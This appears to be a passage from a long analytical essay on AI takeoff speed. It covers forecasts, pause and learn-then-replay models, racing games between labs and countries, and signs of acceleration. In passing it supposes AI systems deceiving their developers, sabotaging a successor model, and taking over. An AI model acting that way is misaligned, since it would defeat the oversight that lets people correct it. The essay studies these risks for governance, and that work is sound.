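*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed public forecasts. Its model of takeoff starts when AI can replace the entire coding staff of an AI project. AI then improves at "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them, until it matches the best human researcher. After that, it improves itself towards superintelligence. A superintelligence would beat the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice as much as they beat the median professional.

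How long this takes depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise, progress slows until developers get more computing power. In the group's simulations, going from the best human researcher to superintelligence sometimes takes only months, but in other runs progress stops accelerating.

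Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, gets a 26% chance from it that the whole takeoff lasts less than a year and a 43% chance that it lasts less than three. He raises these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy. That leaves a 30% chance of one to three years and a 40% chance of longer. Some takeoffs of under a year would still last several months, so he gives a takeoff of months to a few years a chance between 30% and 60%. Kokotajlo, another forecaster, trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.

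Takeoff looks shorter if we count it as ending earlier, when AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that the group's published forecasts for this period have medians ranging from 9 to 18 months. The 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even the forecasters who expect it to take about a year think it could take far longer.

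In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden considered only AI that improves its own software. They extrapolated from how quickly developers have learned to get the same performance out of less computing power. They guessed that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress happening in that time. Because they estimated how much progress would happen in a year, their figures don't directly show when takeoff would end. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* treats research taste as a better thing to track, on the expectation that it would drive any such explosion.

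Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments limit how fast takeoff can be. Suppose an AI picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β*, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction *r* of the hypotheses would lead to progress. Its chance of testing a useful one is

*β* + (1 − *β*) × *r*.

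If *r* is 10%, an AI with a *β* of 0.9 chooses well 91% of the time, and one with a *β* of 0.1 does so 19% of the time. The first therefore progresses about 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses are, the first AI's advantage can't exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). In Luuk's simulations, even an AI that always chose the best hypothesis took about 95 times as long when each test took 100 times as long.

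This limit follows from assuming that each test takes the same time whoever runs it, but a more intelligent AI might invent quicker tests or run thousands at once. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work can go much faster. AI research is largely digital, although its experiments need scarce chips. His argument is therefore stronger against an AI that invents tiny machines within a week than against one that becomes much better at AI research within a year. He doesn't estimate how long takeoff would last.

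Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy is now mainly of historical interest. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. The model's median estimate of the time to close this gap was three years. With his settings, it predicted AGI in 2040, but chips and algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and updated versions predict AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

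### Time for repairs but not for laws

If a correction cycle takes two months, as estimated earlier, an 18-month takeoff allows nine. But AI's capabilities would probably not rise evenly. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff in which AI gets faster at research as it improves. AI takes about 15 months to reach the midpoint of his capability scale and only three more to reach the top. Developers could correct the weaker systems seven times but the strongest ones only once. An intermediate takeoff may therefore end much like a fast one, with little time for correction.

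Legislation can take longer than a takeoff of months to a few years. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, argues that the American government could already require companies to slow down, with hardly any preparation. But a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that a new statute would take a long time. Several committees in each chamber could claim jurisdiction over the bill, the Senate would need 60 votes to end debate, and the two chambers would then have to reconcile their versions. If regulators issued a rule without a new statute, companies could sue and a single judge could suspend it. The reader's example was the Dodd-Frank Act on banking, which became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, four months longer than an 18-month takeoff would last.

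The government could perhaps order a short pause quickly but still not be able to pass lasting rules in time. An international agreement would take even longer, because somebody would have to train inspectors and locate the chips. So gradual strengthening could include improving training methods and fixing security flaws during takeoff, but most of the laws and inspection systems it relied on would have to exist beforehand.

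A decisive act by one laboratory also fits this range badly. Gan uses an estimate of four to eight months for the leading country's lead over its closest rival. For most of an 18-month takeoff, a rival six months behind would have AI nearly as good as the leader's and could fight back, but the gap widens near the end. Under Gan's formula for progress, a rival following the same path six months later is 10% of the way up the scale when the leader is at 29%, and only 29% of the way when the leader reaches the top. The scale is arbitrary, but it illustrates how a leader waiting for a decisive advantage may gain one only in the last few months, when its AI is changing fastest and it has the least time to check it.

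### What a pause buys

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same model of takeoff to work out what a developer could gain by pausing. He assumes that its computing power doubles every six months. At full speed it devotes half of this to improving capabilities, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Four times as much computing power makes capability research twice as fast. The monthly risk of losing control of AI is

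(risk of running the current model + risk per step forward × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slowing down doesn't change the total risk from steps forward unless *S* grows in the meantime, and it lengthens the exposure to models already running.

With 5% of its computing power on safety, the developer adds about 1.03 to *S* in a year, which cuts later risk to 36% of what it would have been. If it pauses capability research and moves the half of its computing power used for that research to safety, *S* grows about 2.2 times as fast, and a year of work cuts later risk to about 11% of what it would have been.

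These figures aren't evidence that pausing works, because Gan fitted the model to get this kind of result. The AI Futures Project had assumed, as an example, that a full-speed takeoff would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would reduce the risk by the same amount. As he says, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

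He also considers less productive safety research. Suppose a regulator caps the monthly risk and guarantees that AI will reach each level of capability at most a year late. The developer then has 30 months to complete an 18-month takeoff. Without any safety knowledge, its final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so the developer has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. Even if it devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, this would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet both conditions.

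### The chips that pile up

Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so takeoff is faster when it resumes. In Gan's model, a developer that pauses for *p* months at the start and then goes back to using half of its computing power for capability research needs another *D* months, where

2^(*p*/12) × (2^(*D*/12) − 1) = 2^1.5 − 1.

| Length of pause (months) | Length of takeoff after the pause (months) | Months from the start to the end |
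|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 23.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 30.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 39.6 |

A one-year pause therefore delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. A three-year pause delays it by almost 22 months but shortens the takeoff to less than four months. People would start that takeoff knowing much more about safety but would have little time to correct anything that went wrong during it.

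Gan's solution is "learn-then-replay". The developer first pauses capability research and uses all its computing power for safety, then goes through takeoff at the original speed. After a year it has four times as much computing power, so it needs only an eighth of it to match its earlier pace of capability research. It can use much of the rest for safety. If safety research is just productive enough for a version of this plan to keep both of the regulator's promises, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The developer would also have to keep most of its chips out of capability research after the pause, which it might not do unless forced to.

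AI could do much of the safety research, since the chips that train new models can also run many copies of existing ones. Someone would have to check that the copies weren't also improving capabilities, but the AI Futures Project thinks regulators will find the two kinds of research hard to tell apart. It therefore proposes making companies publish the results and nearly all the code, so that any company that used the time to improve its models would share the improvement with its competitors. It suggests starting with about 5% of computing power, little enough that it would not matter much if all of it went to capabilities, and raising this to 25% if the arrangement works. But foreign rivals could read the results too, and companies might keep their best code out of safety research to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less relevant to their real systems.

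### Why a month during takeoff may be worth more

A pause before takeoff is easier to arrange than one in the middle of it, but may accomplish less. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives three reasons. Safety researchers can experiment on very powerful systems only once those systems exist, governments usually regulate things after seeing them, and people can learn to live with new AI only by using it. The essay describes what its two authors believe is the view of OpenAI's leadership, though neither fully accepts it.

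One reader of the essay guessed that pausing for six months now would shorten the eventual takeoff by three months, because unused chips and other advances would speed it up. On that guess, an early pause does more harm than good if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months now. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten months now. Together, these guesses imply that a six-month pause would gain six months of today's research and lose the equivalent of thirty.

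A third reader objected that companies can't choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. If this reader is right, a company that hurries now to have more time later may lose time now and gain none later. Extra months would also help only if people used them for safety, and companies that were racing would use them to make their AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning within takeoff. If companies could use only a small, fixed share of their computing power for capability research, most of the delay would come early. The group would prefer to slow the later part, when moving too fast is riskier and AI can help more with alignment and governance. One proposal would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research, which would slow the later stages more. Another would cap each company's risk, as estimated by outside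 experts, at a level such as 1% a month. A company could then speed up when it had good evidence of safety, and would have to stop if it caught its AI trying to sabotage the AI's successor.

A monthly cap on risk limits the total risk only if the number of months is also limited. If three companies each run a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe is about 40% after 17 months and 60% after 30. Delay reduces the total only if the companies use the time to bring their monthly risk well below the cap.

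IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes a narrower rule that would apply only if automated AI research proves dangerous. Regulators would name the riskiest activities and set thresholds in advance. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips towards serving customers or making the research safer. This would leave ordinary AI development alone, but regulators would have to choose the right thresholds before anyone had seen the dangerous stage.

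### A pause by the leader alone

A leader that is six months ahead can pause for longer than six months without falling behind. In Gan's model, its rival initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. As the rival catches up, it has less left to learn, so closing the gap takes about a year. The result depends heavily on how much the rival copies. If it made all its progress through its own research, it would catch up in six months.

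Gan calculates the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe. His answers depend on whether the danger from both countries ends when the first completes its takeoff, or whether the second goes on to complete its own.

| What the two countries do | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the other also finishes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for a year and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
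| The leader pauses for a year and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for two years and do safety research | 7% | 79% |

Pausing greatly reduces the risk if the leader uses the time for safety research and can then protect everyone. Gan's example of such protection is "a defensive intervention", which would be a decisive act. If the leader only makes its own AI safe, the risk is still 94%. But if the rival does its own safety research at its usual pace and also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk falls to 47%. So a leader that pauses still has to choose between a decisive act and gradual strengthening when it decides how to use what it has learned about safety.

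Slowing only the dangerous last stretch can increase the risk if the rival doesn't slow down too. In Gan's simulations, a monthly risk cap lowers the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if we ignore the rival. With the rival racing, the risk to the world rises from 80% to 97%, even if the first country to finish ends the danger. The rival catches up while the leader holds back, which leaves two very powerful AIs, one of them developed without any slowdown. The AI Futures Project's case for slowing late is therefore strongest when the rule covers every leading developer.

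### Rules for several developers

Companies have a similar problem within one country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for one commercial prize. Takeoff lasts 18 months if they race, but all three would be better off under a common rule that stretched it to 69 months. A company that slows down on its own achieves much less, because its rivals only partly match the slowdown.

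Gan also applies this model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each company would still gain as much as before from going faster. The accord could reduce the risk by making companies do more safety work, but even if every company gave 25% of its computing power to safety, the risk in the model would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

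The 69 months would also be hard for one country to use. To take that long, its companies would have to devote less than a thousandth of their computing power to capability research. Gan estimates that a foreign rival would overtake them after about 14 months.

### How long an agreement could last

When two countries pause together, neither loses ground unless the other cheats. But the longer the pause lasts, the faster a cheater could catch up, because both countries keep getting more chips. Gan finds that the weaker country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the stronger one at the start of a joint pause, 8.6 months after a year, and 5.7 months after two years. The gap between their AI systems doesn't change during the pause, but after two years the stronger country has less than half as long to discover the cheating and respond.

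Gan treats this as a game in which each country must prefer complying to cheating, and must also prefer paying for inspections to racing. The time to respond is *w* months, and *m* is the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. Under the payoffs he assumes, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w* to deter cheating, and neither country will pay for a rate above 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 6.9 months, and *w* stays that long until about month 19.

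| Change to the agreement | Last month in which both countries would still support it |
|---|---:|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart its own research | 10.9 |
| Both do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |

Gan says that no evidence guides the most important payoffs, so we shouldn't read these dates as predictions. He also counts a country as losing once a rival passes its paused AI, even though in his simulation the stronger country later restarts and still finishes first. The inspections make cheating a bad bet on average, but a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of succeeding.

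The way the agreement weakens is more convincing than the dates. As long as both countries keep adding chips, a pause gets harder to enforce the longer it lasts, so negotiators might do better to limit chips as well as research. Under Plan A in *AI 2040*, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI is as good as the top human experts, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause is far longer than any of the periods in the table. A pause may also be harder between equals. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the stronger one and didn't need to copy it, it could catch up in 4.4 months at the start, and under Gan's main assumptions no agreement would be possible.

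Gan repeats the calculation for a takeoff that would last 36 months at full speed. The agreement lasts almost exactly as long, but a three-year joint pause now leaves a 10% risk, compared with 2% before. Most of this risk comes from the weaker country, which does less safety research. If inspectors ensure that it does as much as the stronger country, the risk falls below 2%.

### Decisive steps by states

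Governments could take a decisive step that a laboratory could not or should not. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, describe two very different ways to do this. They favour an international "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical controls that would let countries stop dangerous AI development whenever they agreed to. They expect that countries will eventually need it for a worldwide halt.

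The other way is a national project, in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development everywhere. This resembles a laboratory's decisive act, except that a state carries it out. Barnett and Scher rate the project's risks of war, loss of control of the AI and a lasting bad regime as high. For the halt, they rate the first two as low and the third as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and they admit that a halt would be hard to arrange and is not a complete strategy.

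An Off Switch, like the shutdown system Critch imagines, suits an intermediate takeoff because countries could build it beforehand and use it quickly. People who doubt that AI is dangerous could also agree to build it, since building it would not commit anyone to a halt.

Barnett and Scher also discuss a world in which countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This requires less cooperation, but each country must be able to monitor and sabotage the others' projects. That is probably possible while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it might not be if developers learned to use far fewer.

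### Whether ten years would be enough

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Gan summarises the argument, slower progress could give researchers another year or two for alignment, testing and the study of what happens inside models, and today's models make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A year would be a long time in Gan's model. But *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) reports that the only step Anthropic committed to on its own was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The extra time would come from the other two steps, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries, which depend on other people.

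Barnett and Scher think a halt might have to last decades before anyone could safely resume. A researcher who works with the AI Futures Project sees this as one of the main disagreements with MIRI. The researcher understands Yudkowsky to believe that humanity would be doomed even if it paused for ten years and could use AGI to work on aligning superintelligence. The researcher disagrees, and would therefore ask governments for different things.

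Someone more sympathetic to MIRI thought this overstated Yudkowsky's position. In their view, he would still bet on failure after a ten-year pause but would think the odds noticeably better. He would expect developers to neglect the work needed to keep AGI under control for that long. He also thinks alignment requires a kind of philosophical work that AI companies are not attempting. AI could do only part of this work, and some of the thinking has to happen in sequence, so running more copies would not shorten it much. If that is right, Gan's model may overestimate how much pauses help, because in it developers can learn faster by giving safety research a larger share of their computing power.

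A third participant would have liked humanity to spend 1,000 years on the problem and thought three and ten years were both far too short. The researcher replied that people who want 1,000 years might still do best to aim for ten, if they were much more likely to get ten.

The sympathiser put the chance that alignment needs a lot of this slow philosophical work at about 60%, but thought that even 15% would justify an indefinite pause. The researcher answered that at 15% it could easily be better to work on the other 85% of cases. Suppose a ten-year pause is enough in those 85% and useless in the rest, while an indefinite pause always works if people get one. If the chance of getting a ten-year pause is 30%, aiming for one succeeds about 26% of the time, so an indefinite pause is the better aim only if the chance of getting it is above 26%. If ten years is enough in only 40% of cases, that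 threshold falls to 12%.

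## Choosing a strategy before the speed is known

Developers and governments have to choose a strategy while a fast and a slow takeoff are both still possible, because a decisive act and gradual strengthening both need long preparation.

### Weighing the two cases

Let *p* be the probability of a fast takeoff. Preparing for a decisive act is the better choice when

*p* × (its advantage if takeoff is fast) > (1 − *p*) × (its disadvantage if takeoff is slow).

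Suppose, for illustration, that in a fast takeoff, preparing for the act gives a 10% chance of avoiding catastrophe and gradual strengthening gives 2%. In a slow takeoff, preparing for the act gives 30% and gradual strengthening gives 60%. Preparing for the act is then 8 points better if takeoff is fast and 30 points worse if it is slow, so it is the better choice only if the probability of a fast takeoff, *p*, is above 30/38, or about 79%. If it were only 5 points worse in a slow takeoff, the threshold would be 5/13, or about 38%.

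In this example, the act is five times as likely as gradual strengthening to succeed in a fast takeoff, but gradual strengthening is still the better choice for most values of *p*. The comparison depends on differences in percentage points, and the difference in a fast takeoff is small because both strategies usually fail.

One participant in an online debate objected to this kind of reasoning, saying that if we live in a world where survival is hard, we should try to survive in that world instead of hoping for an easier one. Someone replied that we don't know which world we live in. If a slow takeoff is 80% likely, a plan that works half the time in a slow takeoff and never in a fast one has a 40% chance of success. That is much better than the 5% chance of a plan that works 5% of the time in either. The reply is right as long as the 80% estimate isn't wishful thinking.

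Evidence could at least reduce disagreements about *p*. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a podcast. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thinks people can manage the risks. Another, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

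### How much the strategies interfere

The threshold fell from 79% to 38% only because the second calculation assumed that preparing for the act does less damage to gradual strengthening. That damage could come from taking researchers and money away from other work, from the laboratory's secrecy, or from the fear and hostility that Critch expects such plans to cause.

If the damage is small, a mixture may be better than either strategy alone. Suppose that putting most effort into gradual strengthening and some into preparing for a decisive act gives a 7% chance of success in a fast takeoff and 57% in a slow one.

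| Strategy | Success if fast | Success if slow | Overall if *p* = 20% | Overall if *p* = 50% | Overall if *p* = 95% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Decisive act | 10% | 30% | 26% | 20% | 11% |
| Gradual strengthening | 2% | 60% | 48% | 31% | 5% |
| Mixture | 7% | 57% | 47% | 32% | 10% |

The mixture is best whenever *p* is between 37.5% and 90%. But if even modest preparations frightened rivals and governments enough to cut success in a slow takeoff to 45%, the mixture would be best only between 75% and 83%. So when takeoff speed is uncertain, it matters a lot who makes the preparations and how openly. A shutdown system that several governments install together would probably reduce the chance of success in a slow takeoff much less than one laboratory's secret plan to disable its competitors.

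### A race between two developers

The post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* uses a simple game to show how such a plan could cause a race. Two equally capable developers each decide once whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, nothing changes, which each values at 0. Each developer values an AI catastrophe at −1, building the first friendly AI at *u*₁, and its rival building it at a lower value, *u*₂.

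In the first version, whoever succeeds can immediately control all other AI development, so the world runs the risk of catastrophe, *q*, only once, whether one developer races or both do. If one developer races, the other adds no danger by racing too and gains an even chance of being first. The other developer should therefore race, however small the difference between *u*₁ and *u*₂ is.

In the second version, success gives nobody control over the other developer. If both race, the world runs the risk twice and escapes catastrophe with probability (1 − *q*)². Racing against a rival who races is then worthwhile only if

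*q* < (*u*₁ − *u*₂) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + 2).

If *u*₁ is 1 and *u*₂ is 0.6, that means a risk below about 11%. The following table uses the same values and a risk of 60%.

| Your rival | You | Value to you if the first success controls everyone | Value to you if it does not |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Races | Race | −0.28 | −0.71 |
| Races | Hold back | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Holds back | Race | −0.20 | −0.20 |
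| Holds back | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, you should hold back if you expect your rival to. If you expect your rival to race, you should race in the first version and hold back in the second. So a credible plan for a decisive act can trap two developers in a race that both would rather avoid, because neither trusts the other to stop.

The post says its results were not checked carefully, but the conditions given here follow from the payoffs. The assumptions are more questionable. They are that both developers know the risk and agree on it, that neither can change its mind after watching the other, and that no government can intervene. The post also assumes that the act always works, which favours racing.

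The result is sensitive to the game's assumption that racing doesn't make either developer more careless. If a race raised the risk from 60% to above about 64%, each developer would do better to drop out, even in the first version. Developers might not race at all if they understood this, but they might race harder if each believed that only its rival was careless.

In the game, a decisive act also has an advantage once a race is under way, because it lowers the chance of catastrophe. When both developers race at a risk of 60% each, that chance is 60% if the first success ends the danger and 84% if it doesn't. But the lower risk also makes racing more tempting.

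### Counting on later corrections

Relying on gradual strengthening carries the opposite risk. People who expect a slow takeoff may put off difficult preparations because they think weaker systems will show them what to do. If takeoff then lasts two weeks, they will have no tested way to stop a dangerous project and no agreement about who has the authority to order a halt.

A belief in slow takeoff could also affect whether a company releases a particular AI. In an online discussion, one researcher imagined a company with a new system about the size of a human brain, far better than its predecessors but still prone to silly mistakes. Critics warn that the system may be deceiving its developers and may be able to take over the world. The company releases it anyway, arguing that sudden jumps are rare and that no disaster of this kind has happened before, so any alignment problem will be mild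 enough to learn from.

Another researcher thought this scenario quite likely and said he would probably make arguments similar to the company's. Because past increases in size had improved AI by limited amounts, he would think one more was very unlikely to produce a system able to take over. That estimate may be sensible, but the absence of earlier disasters is weak support for it, because there may be none if progress is sudden.

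Some of the necessary work is also hard to speed up. For instance, every developer with enough computing power has to accept the results of safety research, and acceptance can be slow. Scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics.

### Whose work matters

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that takeoff speed also determines whose work matters. In a fast takeoff, he argued, the danger never looks much more obvious than it already did in 2022, so the few people who are already worried do most of the alignment research. In his view, they should try to solve alignment as they would any other technical problem.

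In a slow takeoff, many alignment problems appear first in weaker AI systems that companies want to sell. Industry then assigns many people to these problems, and governments have more reason to fund research and impose rules. The people who worried early should identify and do the work that these much larger groups will neglect. Shlegeris, for example, came to think that developers would use existing models to help evaluate new ones even if nobody worried about extinction had proposed it.

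One reader objected that companies fix only the problems their customers notice. A social network has a reason to change a feed that annoys its users, but users in an echo chamber may like their feed. The reader expected companies to train AI until its faults stopped being visible, so a slow takeoff would not make the danger more obvious. Another reader thought commercial fixes might be useless for later systems, just as a thousand small patches to a self-driving car teach little about anything except that car. If these readers are right, industry will do less of the important work than Shlegeris expected. But his advice would still apply, because hidden faults are the kind of problem others neglect.

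In 2026 the field has features of both cases. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. It counts 40 technical staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the technical total, and 50 at the British government's AI Security Institute. Readers thought the company figures were too low, and the author agreed that they might be. If the true figures were twice as high, the four companies would still employ only about a quarter of technical staff.

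By this count, specialists outside the largest companies do most of the work, as Shlegeris would expect in a fast takeoff. But in a slow takeoff, most of industry's effort would come once the problems became more obvious, so the present numbers are weak evidence about *p*. The trend is not very encouraging, because technical safety staff grows by 21% a year according to the analysis, while one reader estimated that the number of people improving AI's capabilities grows by 30% to 40%. If that number grows by 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher falls by about a tenth every year.

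Concern has spread well beyond the people in this count. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. That is more people than the analysis counted in the safety field, although signing a letter takes less time than doing research.

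### One researcher's choice and everyone's

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for the Global Priorities Project, suggested that a slow takeoff could attract perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Extra research therefore matters more if takeoff is fast (they count a takeoff of months as fast), and they thought safety researchers should generally focus on that case. For the same reason, they thought people should also try to make a slow takeoff more likely.

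Suppose a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much safety research as a fast one, and the value of an extra year of work is inversely proportional to the total amount of research. An extra year is then worth 100 times as much in a fast takeoff, so a researcher should prepare for a fast takeoff if its probability, *p*, is above about 1%. This threshold is far below 79% because one researcher's choice of topic hardly interferes with anyone else's work.

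An overall strategy is different because it can change *p*. With the success rates in the first example and *p* at 80%, preparing for a decisive act succeeds 14% of the time and gradual strengthening 13.6%. If gradual strengthening also includes rules that slow AI development, reducing *p* to 70%, its success rate rises to 19.4%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore think it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a strategic direction.

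Even for individuals, the fast case may deserve less priority than the calculation suggests. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* considers a similar question about when advanced AI will arrive. It accepts that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but adds that people with more time can gather more resources and understand the problem better before the critical period. The same could be true of takeoff speed, since a researcher with five years to train colleagues might achieve more than one whose work has to be ready at once.

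### Recognising the speed in time

People would not need to know *p* so precisely if they could start with one strategy and switch once they saw how fast takeoff was. For that to work, signs of the speed must appear early enough, and the second strategy must still be possible by then.

In the 24-month halving series, for example, the acceleration can be seen only when the second doubling ends, with six months left. If companies take three months to measure and publish the result, outsiders have three months to respond. If the first doubling took 12 days, the second would end with six days left, and any quarterly report would come too late.

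Several signs together would be more useful than one, since each can mislead.

| Sign | Suggests a slower takeoff | Suggests a faster takeoff | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for AI research to double in speed | Stays the same or gets longer | Gets shorter each time | Companies may simply have bought more chips |
| Need for large experiments | AI researchers wait for scarce chips | They progress with few or small experiments | Better methods may remove the need suddenly |
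| AI's share of research | Rises, but people still limit the pace | Rises, and total progress speeds up with it | Writing code is only part of research |
| Revenue from AI | Grows steadily as firms adopt it | Changes little before research accelerates | Adoption can lag, and fast-growing firms can distort totals |

In 2026, the evidence on takeoff speed is hard to interpret, even at the companies that have most of it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, considered Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He argued that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that AI coding tools have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree.

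A higher figure for Anthropic is a fourfold increase in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this to mean that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour. The author thinks Anthropic's AI is very unlikely to have had an effect this large, but would expect advanced AI much sooner if convinced that it had.

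Respondents to a METR (2026) survey thought AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. They thus expected the multiplier to grow by 25% in the coming year, after 54% in the year before, whereas in a fast takeoff its growth would speed up. But METR doubts the size of these estimates, and people who expected AI research to accelerate might not see this in their own work first.

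Anthropic's own assessment did not settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it did not adequately support its case about automated research. The staff survey it cited had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

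Revenue growth can falsely suggest that AI is accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while the other starts with 10% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Todd would count it as a real acceleration if Anthropic kept growing tenfold after it had most of the revenue.

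Suppose a government starts with *p* at 30% and then sees a sign that is four times as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. *p* rises to 63%, which is above the 38% threshold but below the 79% one. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises it to 87%. If preparing for a decisive act would badly damage gradual strengthening, the government has to wait for the second sign, which may leave too little time for the act.

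Outsiders will probably see these signs later than the companies do. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies release voluntarily. Existing tests don't show how much of their research companies have automated, so *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 measures that companies could track. Even when an acceleration is visible, policymakers may not notice it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* compares them to a bystander who can't tell a car going 200 miles an hour from one going 300.

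Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that would make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They advise against having these signs trigger a response automatically, because AI has already passed many remarkable thresholds without any dramatic change in policy. This caution makes sense if there is time to discuss what a sign means. A fast takeoff might not leave enough time, so a short halt for discussion may need to be automatic even if no other response is.

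### Measures that help at any speed

A measure that improves the odds in both a fast and a slow takeoff helps whatever the value of *p*, so people only need to weigh its benefits against its drawbacks. Fist and colleagues make 23 such "low-regret" recommendations to the American government and support giving it the option to pace automated research. Sarma and colleagues similarly favour technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems and track their progress, and places where countries can coordinate.

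They also warn that almost any precaution can seem justified when compared with a catastrophe. Badly designed rules may favour large companies, hinder useful defences and discourage research, a loss nobody can measure. This is a reason to start with measures that are clearly useful whether takeoff is fast or slow.

Good security helps whether takeoff is fast or slow. If a thief copies the leading developer's best model, the developer loses its lead and the time it had for a decisive act or careful testing. In a slow takeoff, security also keeps dangerous systems in fewer hands while others build defences. Since secret discoveries make it easier for one actor to dominate, a company should guard its models closely but still share what it learns about safety.

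Monitoring helps people see both how fast AI is improving and whether it is misbehaving. It has to be frequent. Sarma and colleagues say annual assessments will be too slow if very powerful systems arrive in the late 2020s. Inspectors already working inside a company could report an acceleration within days, while those hired after the first alarm would still be learning how the company works.

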